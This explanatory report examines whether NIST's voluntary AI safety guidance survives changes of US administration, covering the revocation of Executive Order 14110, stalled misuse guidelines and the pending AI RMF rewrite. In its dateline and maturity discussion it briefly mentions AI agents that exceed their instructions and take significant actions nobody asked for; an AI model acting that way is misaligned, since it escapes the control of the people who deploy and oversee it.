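# Can Developers Depend on US Federal AI Safety Guidance When Administrations Change?

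## What is federal AI safety guidance, and what would make it dependable?

Federal AI safety guidance is the advice that US government agencies publish on testing AI systems and managing the harm they might do. It consists of documents, software tools and published test results. Following it is voluntary. Most of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Department of Commerce. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has revoked the presidential order behind much of this work, told NIST to rewrite its main framework and twice renamed its AI testing center. When the guidance changes like this, smaller developers have the fewest other resources to rely on. These are companies and groups that build or adapt AI without a large safety team or a testing agreement with the government.

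### Why anyone follows advice they can ignore

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to fix a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" (NIST, 2009) that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, according to *NIST*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE. Its work includes atomic clocks, computer chips and the electric grid. NIST's AI guidance is voluntary because the agency regulates no industry and has no power to make the guidance mandatory.

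Lawyers often use "guidance" in a narrower sense. *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, covers statements in which an agency explains how it interprets a law or plans to use its powers. Those statements generally don't bind anyone either, but companies may feel pressure to obey them because the agency that wrote them may also enforce the rules. NIST can't exert that pressure, so companies need other reasons to use its advice.

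Companies and others follow NIST's voluntary advice partly because it is free, written for organizations of any size, and developed with outside help. Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) reports that Elham Tabassi of NIST, while the agency was planning the framework, expected that involving companies and researchers early could lead more of them to adopt it. The advice also provides a shared vocabulary. A hospital buying software and the ten-person company selling it can use the same published definition of "robust" and discuss the product instead of what the word means. Some state laws and private contracts also cite NIST documents, which gives the advice consequences that NIST itself did not attach to it.

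### Who can undo what

How easily a new president can change a piece of guidance depends on its legal footing. A statute is the firmest, because a president cannot repeal or amend one alone, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted in FAS's *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. Undoing a statute takes another act of Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

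An executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, is much easier to remove. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that a later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order. The president doesn't have to wait or consult the public first. Congress can make an order's contents last by writing them into law, and it can cancel the legal effect of an order that relies on power Congress delegated. Revoking an order ends the instruction to produce documents under it, but doesn't by itself delete the ones agencies have already produced.

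Much guidance rests only on an agency's decision to publish it. To repeal a regulation, an agency must generally publish a proposal, take comments, consider them and publish a final rule, which usually cannot take effect for another 30 days. An agency can withdraw guidance without these steps unless a specific statute requires them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024). A new president can also order agency heads to withdraw discretionary guidance immediately. Because NIST is part of a cabinet department, its own judgment offers little protection if the White House is determined to withdraw its guidance.

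White House plans, such as the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, are lists of recommended actions. The White House that wrote a plan can amend it at will, and the next one can stop mentioning it. Plans are therefore formally the weakest basis for guidance, but they can still influence agencies while the administration that wrote them is in office. NIST, for example, includes the Action Plan among the "Executive Orders and Directions" behind its AI work.

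A single document can have several of these footings at once, and NIST's best-known piece of AI guidance does.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, is a general method for finding and handling the risks of an AI system. Congress directed NIST to produce it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over a presidential veto, according to the law firm Wiley's *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The US Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020) gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework and required it to "periodically update" the result.

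NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, nine months before President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI. The framework therefore never depended on that order, and its legal basis did not change when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce content such as text and images, was tied to the order. NIST (2024) released the draft for comment as one of several documents issued in response to it.

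The statute gives the framework only limited protection, though. Congress required a framework that defines certain terms, including safety, fairness and bias, and barred NIST from requiring particular products. But it did not fix the framework's wording or set a notice period for changes, asking only that NIST work "in collaboration with other public and private sector organizations". So a president can't abolish the duty to have a framework, but can press NIST to rewrite much of it, as the White House did through the Action Plan.

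The content is organized into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks them down into 72 numbered outcomes. Suppose a ten-person company adapts a language model to answer tenants' questions on behalf of landlords. One outcome from each function would look roughly like this:

- Govern: the company keeps an inventory of every AI system it runs, including the trial version somebody set up last spring and forgot.
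- Map: it writes down what the assistant is for, who will use it and where, and what could go wrong, such as a tenant relying on a wrong answer about eviction.
- Measure: it tests the assistant regularly for safety risks, and checks that it fails safely when a question goes beyond what it knows.
- Manage: it sets up a way to switch the assistant off if it misbehaves, and names the person responsible for doing so.

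The framework sets no pass marks. A system's remaining risk must not exceed the organization's "risk tolerance", which the organization sets itself. Users can also pick the listed outcomes that suit their resources, rather than having to achieve all of them. This flexibility makes the framework usable by a small company, but leaves that company with the hardest part, deciding what test to run and what result is good enough. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests more specific steps.

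NIST developed this guidance in public. It published a request for information on 29 July 2021, held a workshop that October and issued a concept paper in December. In 2022 it released two full drafts, for workshops in March and October, and took written comments on both. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) records these steps, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted more than 240 contributors to the public comments. The process took 18 months. A company that followed it had several chances to see the proposed guidance and object, which makes the process a useful baseline for judging later changes.

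### The testing center and the main dates

NIST also houses a body that tests advanced AI models and writes voluntary advice on testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report calls it "the center" throughout, although its job has changed along with its name.

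The latest name follows from a presidential order requiring federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In recent federal titles, "SI" means AI.

For the laws, orders and White House plan up to July 2025, the dates below follow NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*.

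- 3 December 2020: President Trump signs an order setting principles for federal agencies' own use of AI.
- 1 January 2021: The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 becomes law.
- 29 July 2021: NIST asks the public for information to help it draft the AI RMF.
- 9 August 2022: The CHIPS and Science Act becomes law, directing NIST to continue its AI work.
- 26 January 2023: NIST releases AI RMF 1.0.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
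- November 2023: The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute.
- July 2024: NIST publishes the Generative AI Profile.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: President Trump orders a review of actions that agencies took under it.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the center CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, with a task for NIST to revise the AI RMF.
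- 29 September 2026: President Trump signs the "super intelligence" order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
- Autumn 2026: The center takes the name CAISSI.
- 8 October 2026: Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports the launch of a Super Intelligence Force to carry out a White House accord with six leading developers.
- 12 October 2026: Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relays a report that three senior officials will leave the center for the White House.
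- October 2026: The center and two security agencies publish ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: NIST (2026) issues a draft on attacks against AI systems, with comments open until 18 December.
- 24 November 2026: The center seeks comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

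### Four tests of dependable guidance

A developer can depend on guidance if it stays available, changes only with notice and stated reasons, rests on technical judgment and is kept up to date. Guidance can meet some of these conditions and not others, so it helps to assess each one separately.

Availability means that anyone can still find and read the document, including older versions cited in contracts or product manuals. If the official page disappeared, a large company would have its own copies and staff who could rebuild a testing method, but a company of ten people might have no other method. Presidents have also changed the rules for keeping guidance public. In 2019 President Trump ordered every agency to set up a public database of its guidance, and President Biden revoked that order on 20 January 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

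The 2019 order had also required agencies to seek comments on significant guidance before issuing it, with some exceptions. This notice gives a small company time to adjust, which it needs because the person who would rewrite its procedures probably has another full-time job there. Explaining changes to guidance matters at least as much. If an agency drops a passage on some risk from a document without explanation, a safety team can work out whether the passage was mistaken, outdated or merely unwelcome to the people in charge. But a company without such a team can't tell whether it should drop the matching safeguard from its own product. The Congressional Research Service describes a proposal to have agencies explain in writing each time they depart from their guidance.

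Technical grounding is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A workable standard is whether evidence about how AI systems behave, and experience of using the guidance, explain what it contains and how it changes. Guidance that meets this standard can still include value judgments, which NIST can't avoid because Congress told it to define fairness and bias. NIST set itself roughly this standard when it wrote, on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page on public engagement, that it expected to revise the framework after users had gained several years of experience and researchers had advanced the field. A large developer can check a recommended test against its own experiments and discard it if it doesn't work, but a small one mostly has to trust the recommendation, so it is hurt more if the recommendation is wrong.

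Finally, guidance has to keep up with the technology. NIST finished AI RMF 1.0 about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and Congress required updates to the framework but didn't say how often. By October 2026, federal agencies were writing advice about AI agents that take significant actions nobody asked for. Companies with researchers can use the technical literature to cover what the older guidance lacks, but a company without them may run a 2023 procedure on a 2026 system, find no problems and reasonably believe it has done its job.

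## What did revoking Executive Order 14110 take away, and what stayed?

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, he ended a reporting duty for developers of the largest AI models and closed off two ways NIST's voluntary advice might have become compulsory. Two unfinished projects also lost the order's support. But he didn't withdraw the guidance NIST had already completed, which is the part a small company is most likely to use.

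### What President Biden had ordered

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 fills 36 pages of the government's daily journal, the Federal Register, as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and ranges from civil rights to cloud computing. NIST's main assignments take up less than a page. Biden gave the agency 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to:

- write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI;
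- write a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for building software with fewer security holes, to cover generative AI and "dual-use foundation models";
- start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on abilities that could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- set guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help make testing environments available.

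Biden defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is, or could easily become, very good at something dangerous. One of his examples was making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon.

Developers could ignore this advice, but the other half of Biden's plan was mandatory. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or planning to, to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The smallest reportable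 cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, so at full speed it would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. A ten-person company adapting someone else's language model does no training on this scale.

Biden wanted companies to report on tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", so NIST's voluntary red-teaming guidelines would have shaped what a few large developers had to tell the government in these reports.

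Executive Order 14110 also created a second way to make the AI RMF mandatory, through rules for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The Department of Homeland Security was to add the framework to safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps toward making all or part of them mandatory.

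### How President Trump revoked it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148. Biden's AI order is the 59th of 78 items listed, which also cover pandemic policy, Arctic drilling and the line of succession at the Department of Agriculture. In the opening explanation, Trump attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation but doesn't mention AI. He told the directors of two White House policy councils to review government actions taken under all 78 items and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

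Three days later, Trump gave specific instructions about AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told three advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with his policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If they couldn't finish at once, they were to grant any exemptions the old rules allowed until they could. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

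Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. Trump's later Executive Order 14179 left each agency action taken under Biden's order in place until somebody decided to change it. People sometimes say that these actions were revoked too. For example, the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organization, incorrectly states in its database of AI policies that Executive Order 14179 revoked Biden's order "and all actions taken under it".

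That distinction probably gave developers little comfort at the time. Trump set no deadline for finishing the main review, and neither order required the reviewers to publish their findings. A company using the Generative AI Profile in February 2025 had no official way to learn whether the Profile had passed the review. Lawyers were also unsure what would happen. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that attention was turning to how the new administration would handle existing projects. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* described the full impact as "still being assessed".

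### What happened to each product

The table follows the main products of Biden's order to December 2026. For NIST's documents, "final" means only that NIST finished them.

| Product | Date | Final? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | 26 July 2024 | Yes | Available, while NIST revises the AI RMF |
| Secure software companion (NIST SP 800-218A) | 26 July 2024 | Yes | Apparently still current |
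| Guidelines on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) | Drafts of 26 July 2024 and 15 January 2025 | No | Unfinished |
| Commerce's reporting rule | Proposed 11 September 2024 | No | Not in force, and apparently dormant |
| Budget office memos M-24-10 and M-24-18 | March and September 2024 | Yes | Replaced in April 2025 |

NIST released much of this work on the deadline Biden had set. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) lists three final documents, the first draft of the misuse guidelines, and Dioptra, a free software package for testing how AI systems hold up against attacks. One of the final documents, the Generative AI Profile, was still on a NIST list of AI RMF resources in June 2026, seventeen months after Trump revoked the order that had called for it.

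The evidence for the secure software companion is less direct. NIST doesn't appear to have withdrawn it, and the Trump administration has supported the framework it extends, the Secure Software Development Framework. In June 2025, Trump ordered NIST to set up a consortium with industry and develop guidance on how to put that framework into practice (Federal Register, 2025). This makes NIST less likely to drop the AI companion, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will update it.

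#### The misuse guidelines

NIST's testing center came close to finishing AI 800-1, its advice on stopping people from using powerful models to cause serious harm. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the center published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. The second draft added appendices on measuring misuse risk and on chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

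Some of the new material would have been useful to smaller developers. The center adapted the advice for developers of open models, which other people can download and modify, and added content for companies elsewhere in the supply chain. For example, a company that builds a chemistry tutor on another firm's model can't redo the original developer's safety training, but it still has to decide which tests to run on its own product and how to handle users who ask for something dangerous.

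Trump's revocation didn't stop the consultation. NIST updated the announcement on 4 February and kept inviting comments until 15 March. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, praised the guidance as "structured and pragmatic" and noted that the draft included some of the group's earlier suggestions. No final version appears to have followed.

It's hard to say how much of this the revocation caused. NIST could have finished the guidelines without a presidential order, but it no longer had an instruction to do so, and the Commerce Department renamed the center that June. Either change might have been enough to stall the work. A company can still learn from a draft, but it would have a harder time citing one in a contract because NIST hasn't settled on the text.

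#### The reporting rule

Commerce collected some reports before the revocation. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

The bureau then proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would notify the bureau every quarter about their current work and their plans for the next six months. If they had anything to report, the bureau would send more detailed questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements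 for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the bureau kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the networking speed threshold for clusters from 100 gigabits per second, the figure in Biden's order, to 300.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau hadn't issued a final rule when Trump took office. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces a Commerce agenda that still listed the rule at the "final rule stage" that September. That listing is weak evidence that anybody was working on the rule, because an agency can carry an old entry forward from one agenda to the next. A 2026 summary of the department's agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't list the rule as pending or withdrawn, but it covers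 only regulations that affect international trade.

Commerce could probably still require these reports without new legislation. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The earlier Executive Order 13603 had delegated that power to Commerce, and it isn't among the 78 items Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation therefore removed Commerce's instruction to collect the reports, but not its authority to ask for them.

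#### The budget office memos

The two memos from the Office of Management and Budget were binding on federal agencies, so they mattered to a small company mainly if it wanted to sell to one. M-24-10 governed how agencies used AI, and M-24-18 governed how they bought it. The office replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April 2025, about ten days after Trump's deadline.

This was the most orderly change of the five. Trump named the documents and set a date, and the budget office published replacements that a vendor could compare with the originals. By contrast, a company relying on the misuse guidelines got neither a replacement nor a clear statement that work on them had ended.

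### Did revocation end federal safety guidance?

Revoking the order did not withdraw guidance that was already finished. Biden's order had told NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a one-time task that NIST completed six months before the revocation. No duty remained to cancel, and NIST could keep the document or remove it.

The revocation mostly ended continuing duties. Commerce no longer had to collect information from developers or keep the computing thresholds up to date. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure no longer had to assess the risks of AI there every year, and the White House no longer had to work toward making guidelines based on the AI RMF mandatory. A smaller developer might not notice any of this directly, but it might be affected later if the government knows less about the large models its products depend on.

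Congress had separately assigned NIST some of the same work. NIST's page of AI mandates, last updated in March 2026, marks Biden's order as rescinded but still lists the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That law directs NIST to set up testbeds for trustworthy AI and reinforces the 2020 Act by calling on NIST to publish best practices. So NIST still has a legal reason to help people test AI systems. But Congress, unlike Biden, didn't ask for a red-teaming guide by a particular date, so an administration can comply with the law while leaving that document unfinished.

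Someone still has to maintain the finished documents. Congress requires NIST to update the AI RMF periodically, but it didn't mention a generative AI companion. Biden ordered NIST to develop one but set no schedule for revising it. NIST wrote the resulting Profile for the systems of mid-2024, and it can go out of date even if no one withdraws it.

### Was the order a barrier?

The administration objected to the order on two grounds. Trump described the old policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order for much the same reasons, claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

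Biden's Commerce Department had already largely answered the complaint about burdens. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would meet the proposed reporting thresholds, all of them well resourced, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the reports would help ensure that AI was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. It also noted that defense suppliers were building AI into military equipment, where an unreliable model could get someone killed. These are national security arguments, and Trump names national security as an aim of his own AI policy.

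The worry about burdens had some basis, though. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered more companies over time unless Commerce raised it. Biden also planned in the order to turn some voluntary guidance into requirements for infrastructure owners, which gave people some reason to fear that NIST's advice would become regulation.

The complaint about ideology also had some basis. Biden made advancing equity one of his eight principles for AI. In explaining it, he cited the AI RMF alongside an order on racial equity that Trump revoked on the same day as the AI order. This may help explain why the new administration was suspicious of a technical framework. However, Biden's main assignments to NIST, which led to the documents in the table, concern software security, dangerous capabilities and testing, and don't mention equity.

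Neither complaint fits the misuse guidelines very well. The guidelines were voluntary, so they imposed no reporting burden, and their new appendices covered chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the administration had a technical objection, stating it would have helped developers. The company with the chemistry tutor has only a January 2025 draft and no explanation of why NIST stopped there.

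## What has the order to rewrite the NIST risk framework changed so far?

By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the White House asked for a revision, the text of the AI RMF had apparently not changed, and version 1.0 of January 2023 was still current. NIST has posted notices that a new version is coming and has put off updating the companion Playbook until it is released. The revision could be very small, because the framework never mentions two of the three subjects the White House wants removed by name.

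### What the White House asked for

In a single sentence of the AI Action Plan, the White House instructed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House set no deadline, and didn't mention public comment or say what should replace the deleted passages.

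The sentence comes from the plan's section on free speech, where the White House argues that developers should build AI with freedom of expression in mind and that government policy shouldn't interfere. This reasoning fits misinformation best. If a federal agency lists misinformation as a risk, a cautious company might filter claims that are merely disputed, and the government would have influenced what people can read without passing a law. The White House also objects to "social engineering agendas", which is presumably why it wants references to diversity, equity and inclusion removed. It gives no reason for removing those to climate change.

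The plan as a whole isn't hostile to NIST. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name the agency. Among other things, the White House wants NIST to:

- publish guidelines that federal agencies can use to evaluate AI systems themselves;
- test leading Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate;
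- consider turning its deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline, with a benchmark for forensic tools;
- help write security standards for AI data centers;
- bring together industries such as healthcare and agriculture to develop national AI standards and measure how much AI raises productivity.

The White House blames the slow adoption of AI in fields like healthcare partly on a lack of clear "governance and risk mitigation standards". The AI RMF's purpose is roughly to help organizations govern AI and reduce its risks.

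The instruction names only the framework, not the Generative AI Profile or the Playbook, but those could also change. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House tells its budget office to work with all agencies to find, revise or repeal guidance documents that "unnecessarily hinder" AI development, and it doesn't exempt NIST's.

### Where the revision stands

On the web version of the framework, NIST has posted the White House's instruction and a notice that a revision is in progress. In mid-2026, NIST's main framework page had a shorter notice. Neither notice gives a date.

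The March 2026 slides, which NIST prepared for its outside advisory committee, contain only one line on the revised framework, a "Revised NIST AI RMF" listed under "Looking Ahead" near the end. NIST gave much more detail about other tasks from the same plan, including a schedule running to September 2026 for the deepfake project and a sequence of steps for data center security, starting with an industry workshop.

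NIST doesn't appear to have published a draft, announced a release date or opened a comment period since the order to rewrite the framework. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, still listed the framework as of its last update on 30 September 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to rename AI. The page already had the new name. NIST's online copy of the framework's numbered outcomes still has the heading about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, which suggests that NIST hasn't quietly edited the framework either.

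Sixteen months is a long time for this revision, given that NIST developed the whole framework in 18. If the revision isn't out by late January 2027, it will have taken longer than the original. NIST has moved faster on other work from the Action Plan. It held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and had published a report on it by 2 November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST hasn't explained why the framework is taking longer. It may be making bigger technical changes at the same time, or it may consider the revision a low priority.

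In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST committed to a process for changing the framework. A minor revision would raise the second number, to 1.1, and a major one would raise the first. A version table would give the date and a description of every change. NIST also aimed to update the framework through "an open, transparent process" in which everyone affected could contribute, and expected to hold a formal review with outside input by 2028. But NIST made these commitments itself, and Congress asked only for collaboration. If NIST cut the passages without taking comments, it would go back on what it wrote in 2023 but probably wouldn't break the law.

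In January 2025, NIST (2025) pointed readers of the framework's web page to a State Department guide on managing AI risks to human rights. By mid-2026, that entry was gone from the page, with no explanation. This may have nothing to do with the revision, since the White House didn't mention human rights in its instruction and the guide belonged to another department.

### How much text is at stake?

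The framework's explanatory text, including the introduction and appendices, describes the risks of AI and how to think about them. Its Core has 19 categories, divided into 72 numbered outcomes that NIST calls subcategories. Cutting a subcategory removes something a company might do, rather than only changing the background reading.

The table covers the framework's running text but not its figures. "Related" passages and subcategories deal with a subject without using the White House's term for it, so deciding which ones to count took some judgment. The "related" columns leave out general discussion of bias in the explanatory text.

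| Subject | Uses of the term itself | Related explanatory passages | Related subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Two: the heading of GOVERN 3, and a list of experts in an appendix | About 12, on diverse teams or equitable outcomes | GOVERN 3.1, MAP 1.2, MEASURE 2.11 |
| Climate change | None | About 10, on the environment, the planet or sustainability | MAP 1.1, MEASURE 2.12 |

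Read literally, the instruction requires NIST only to reword one category heading and delete one kind of expert from a list in an appendix. All 72 subcategories would remain. Early commentary gave a different impression. For example, Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary for companies, states that NIST will remove references to all three subjects, which suggests that the framework contains them.

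NIST could also read the instruction broadly and remove passages that touch on these subjects without naming them. It would then have to decide where each subject ends. For example, a data center's electricity use is obviously connected to climate change, but its water use is mostly a separate problem, and the framework's phrase "environmental impact" covers both.

### What would a user lose?

The ten-person company with the assistant for tenants is a useful test.

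#### GOVERN 3: who makes the decisions

GOVERN 3 prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in risk management. Under GOVERN 3.1, one of its two subcategories, a diverse team informs decisions about risk. NIST's examples of diversity include disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics. For the tenant company, the useful part is probably asking somebody who has handled evictions or been through one. NIST could delete the word "demographics" and keep this part. If it deleted the whole subcategory, the company would still have MEASURE 1.3, which covers consulting outside experts, users and affected communities where necessary.

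GOVERN 3.2 covers human oversight, such as who checks the assistant's answers and who can overrule them. It has nothing to do with workforce diversity, but an editor who removed the whole GOVERN 3 category because of its title would remove it too. That would also affect MAP 3.5, where companies define their oversight procedures in line with their policies "from the GOVERN function", because the framework would no longer tell them to write those policies. Removing GOVERN 3.2 would be a loss for safety, and nobody in the White House has asked for it.

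MAP 1.2 is easier to edit. It covers the mix of people who work out how and where the company will use the system, and NIST could drop "demographic diversity" while keeping the references to expertise in the subject and in user experience.

#### MEASURE 2.11: fairness and bias

The biggest potential loss is MEASURE 2.11, under which a company evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Suppose the tenant company tests its assistant on 1,000 questions, and it correctly answers 95% of the 900 written by fluent English speakers but only 60% of the 100 written by people still learning English. The overall score is 91.5%, which might look good enough to release the product. A company that checks for bias has a reason to split the results by group and find the lower score.

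Some protection would remain without MEASURE 2.11. NIST's explanatory text on accuracy mentions breaking down results by data segment, and GOVERN 1.1 covers legal requirements, which for a housing product include anti-discrimination laws. But a ten-person company is less likely to find a passing remark in the background text than a numbered task.

NIST has good grounds for keeping the MEASURE 2.11 subcategory. Its wording doesn't mention diversity, equity or inclusion, and Congress told NIST to define fairness and bias in the framework. NIST describes three kinds of bias (systemic, statistical and human-cognitive) and notes that each can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Some bias is ordinary statistical error, whatever one's view of diversity programs. For example, a model trained mostly on leases from one state may do worse on leases from another.

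#### MEASURE 2.12: environmental impact

MEASURE 2.12 covers assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. Removing it would barely affect the tenant company, which does very little training. A company that trains its own models would lose a reminder to record its energy and water use. It would still see the cost on its utility bills, but not the effects on anyone else. MAP 1.1 would lose only the words "the planet" from the end of a long list of who or what an AI system might affect.

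Even a careless edit that deleted all of GOVERN 3, MEASURE 2.11 and MEASURE 2.12 would leave 68 of the 72 subcategories. The company would still have those on safety testing, security, privacy, incident response and switching off a system that does not behave as intended.

### The Generative AI Profile

The same deletions would cut deeper into the Generative AI Profile, a document the White House didn't name. NIST (2024) organized the Profile around twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and three of them overlap with the White House's list:

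- **Information integrity:** AI makes it easier to produce content that blurs fact and fiction, including for large-scale disinformation and misinformation campaigns.
- **Harmful bias or homogenization:** AI can amplify existing biases, work worse for some groups or languages, or produce outputs that are too alike.
- **Environmental impacts:** training and running large models takes a lot of computing power, which can harm ecosystems.

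The other nine risks would stay, including help with chemical or biological weapons, data privacy, information security and "confabulation", NIST's word for a model confidently stating something false. So if NIST removed information integrity, the tenant company would still have guidance on its main worry, a wrong answer about eviction. A company selling a voice-cloning tool would lose more, because its main danger is customers deliberately producing fakes. Removing information integrity would also be an odd choice for this White House, which asks NIST elsewhere in the Action Plan to help courts and investigators deal with deepfakes.

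It's debatable whether the instruction covers the Profile. The Profile could be considered part of the framework because its official title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. But NIST published it separately, and the mid-2026 notice of revision mentions only AI RMF 1.0. The word "misinformation" appears in the Profile, which the White House didn't name, but does not appear in AI RMF 1.0, which the White House told NIST to remove it from.

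Changing the framework could disrupt the Profile even if NIST left the Profile alone, because NIST grouped the Profile's suggested actions under the framework's subcategories. If NIST removed MEASURE 2.11 from the framework, the Profile's advice on testing for bias would be listed under a subcategory that no longer existed, and NIST would have to renumber the advice, move it or drop it.

NIST had expected to revise the Profile by adding risks and suggested actions as the technology developed and empirical evidence indicated "additional risks", according to a passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. The White House instead wants some risks removed, but it cited no evidence that they are unreal or unimportant.

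### Is this removing politics or removing risks?

A supporter of the edits can argue that they remove political content from a technical document and leave its method intact. For the framework, the count mostly supports this, since none of the four functions depends on the GOVERN 3 heading. Users can also add back any risk that was removed, because MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of "each identified impact". Some of the content also looks more like a social goal than a measurement. For example, NIST wrote in the framework that diverse teams share ideas more openly, but cited no research there to support the claim.

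NIST is also still building on the framework. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which NIST says will guide operators toward specific risk management practices. Tech Jack Solutions' *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Concept Note for Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation as the sectors covered and describes the note as non-binding. NIST probably would not have started this profile if it expected the revision to remove the core of the framework.

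Critics can answer that some of these subjects are recognized risks, and that people use a framework so that they don't have to think of every risk themselves. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC, includes environmental effects among the impacts that companies should consider under the measure function. Arnold & Porter warned in July 2025 that companies relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they want to keep protecting against the risks NIST removes. A bank can pay someone to do that, but the tenant company may never learn that anything is missing.

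This objection is strong for MEASURE 2.11 and for information integrity in the Profile, but weak for most of the rest. NIST would remove hardly any risks if it read the instruction literally, but a broad reading would deprive small developers of a useful test for bias. Whether a draft keeps MEASURE 2.11 and GOVERN 3.2 is therefore the first thing to check.

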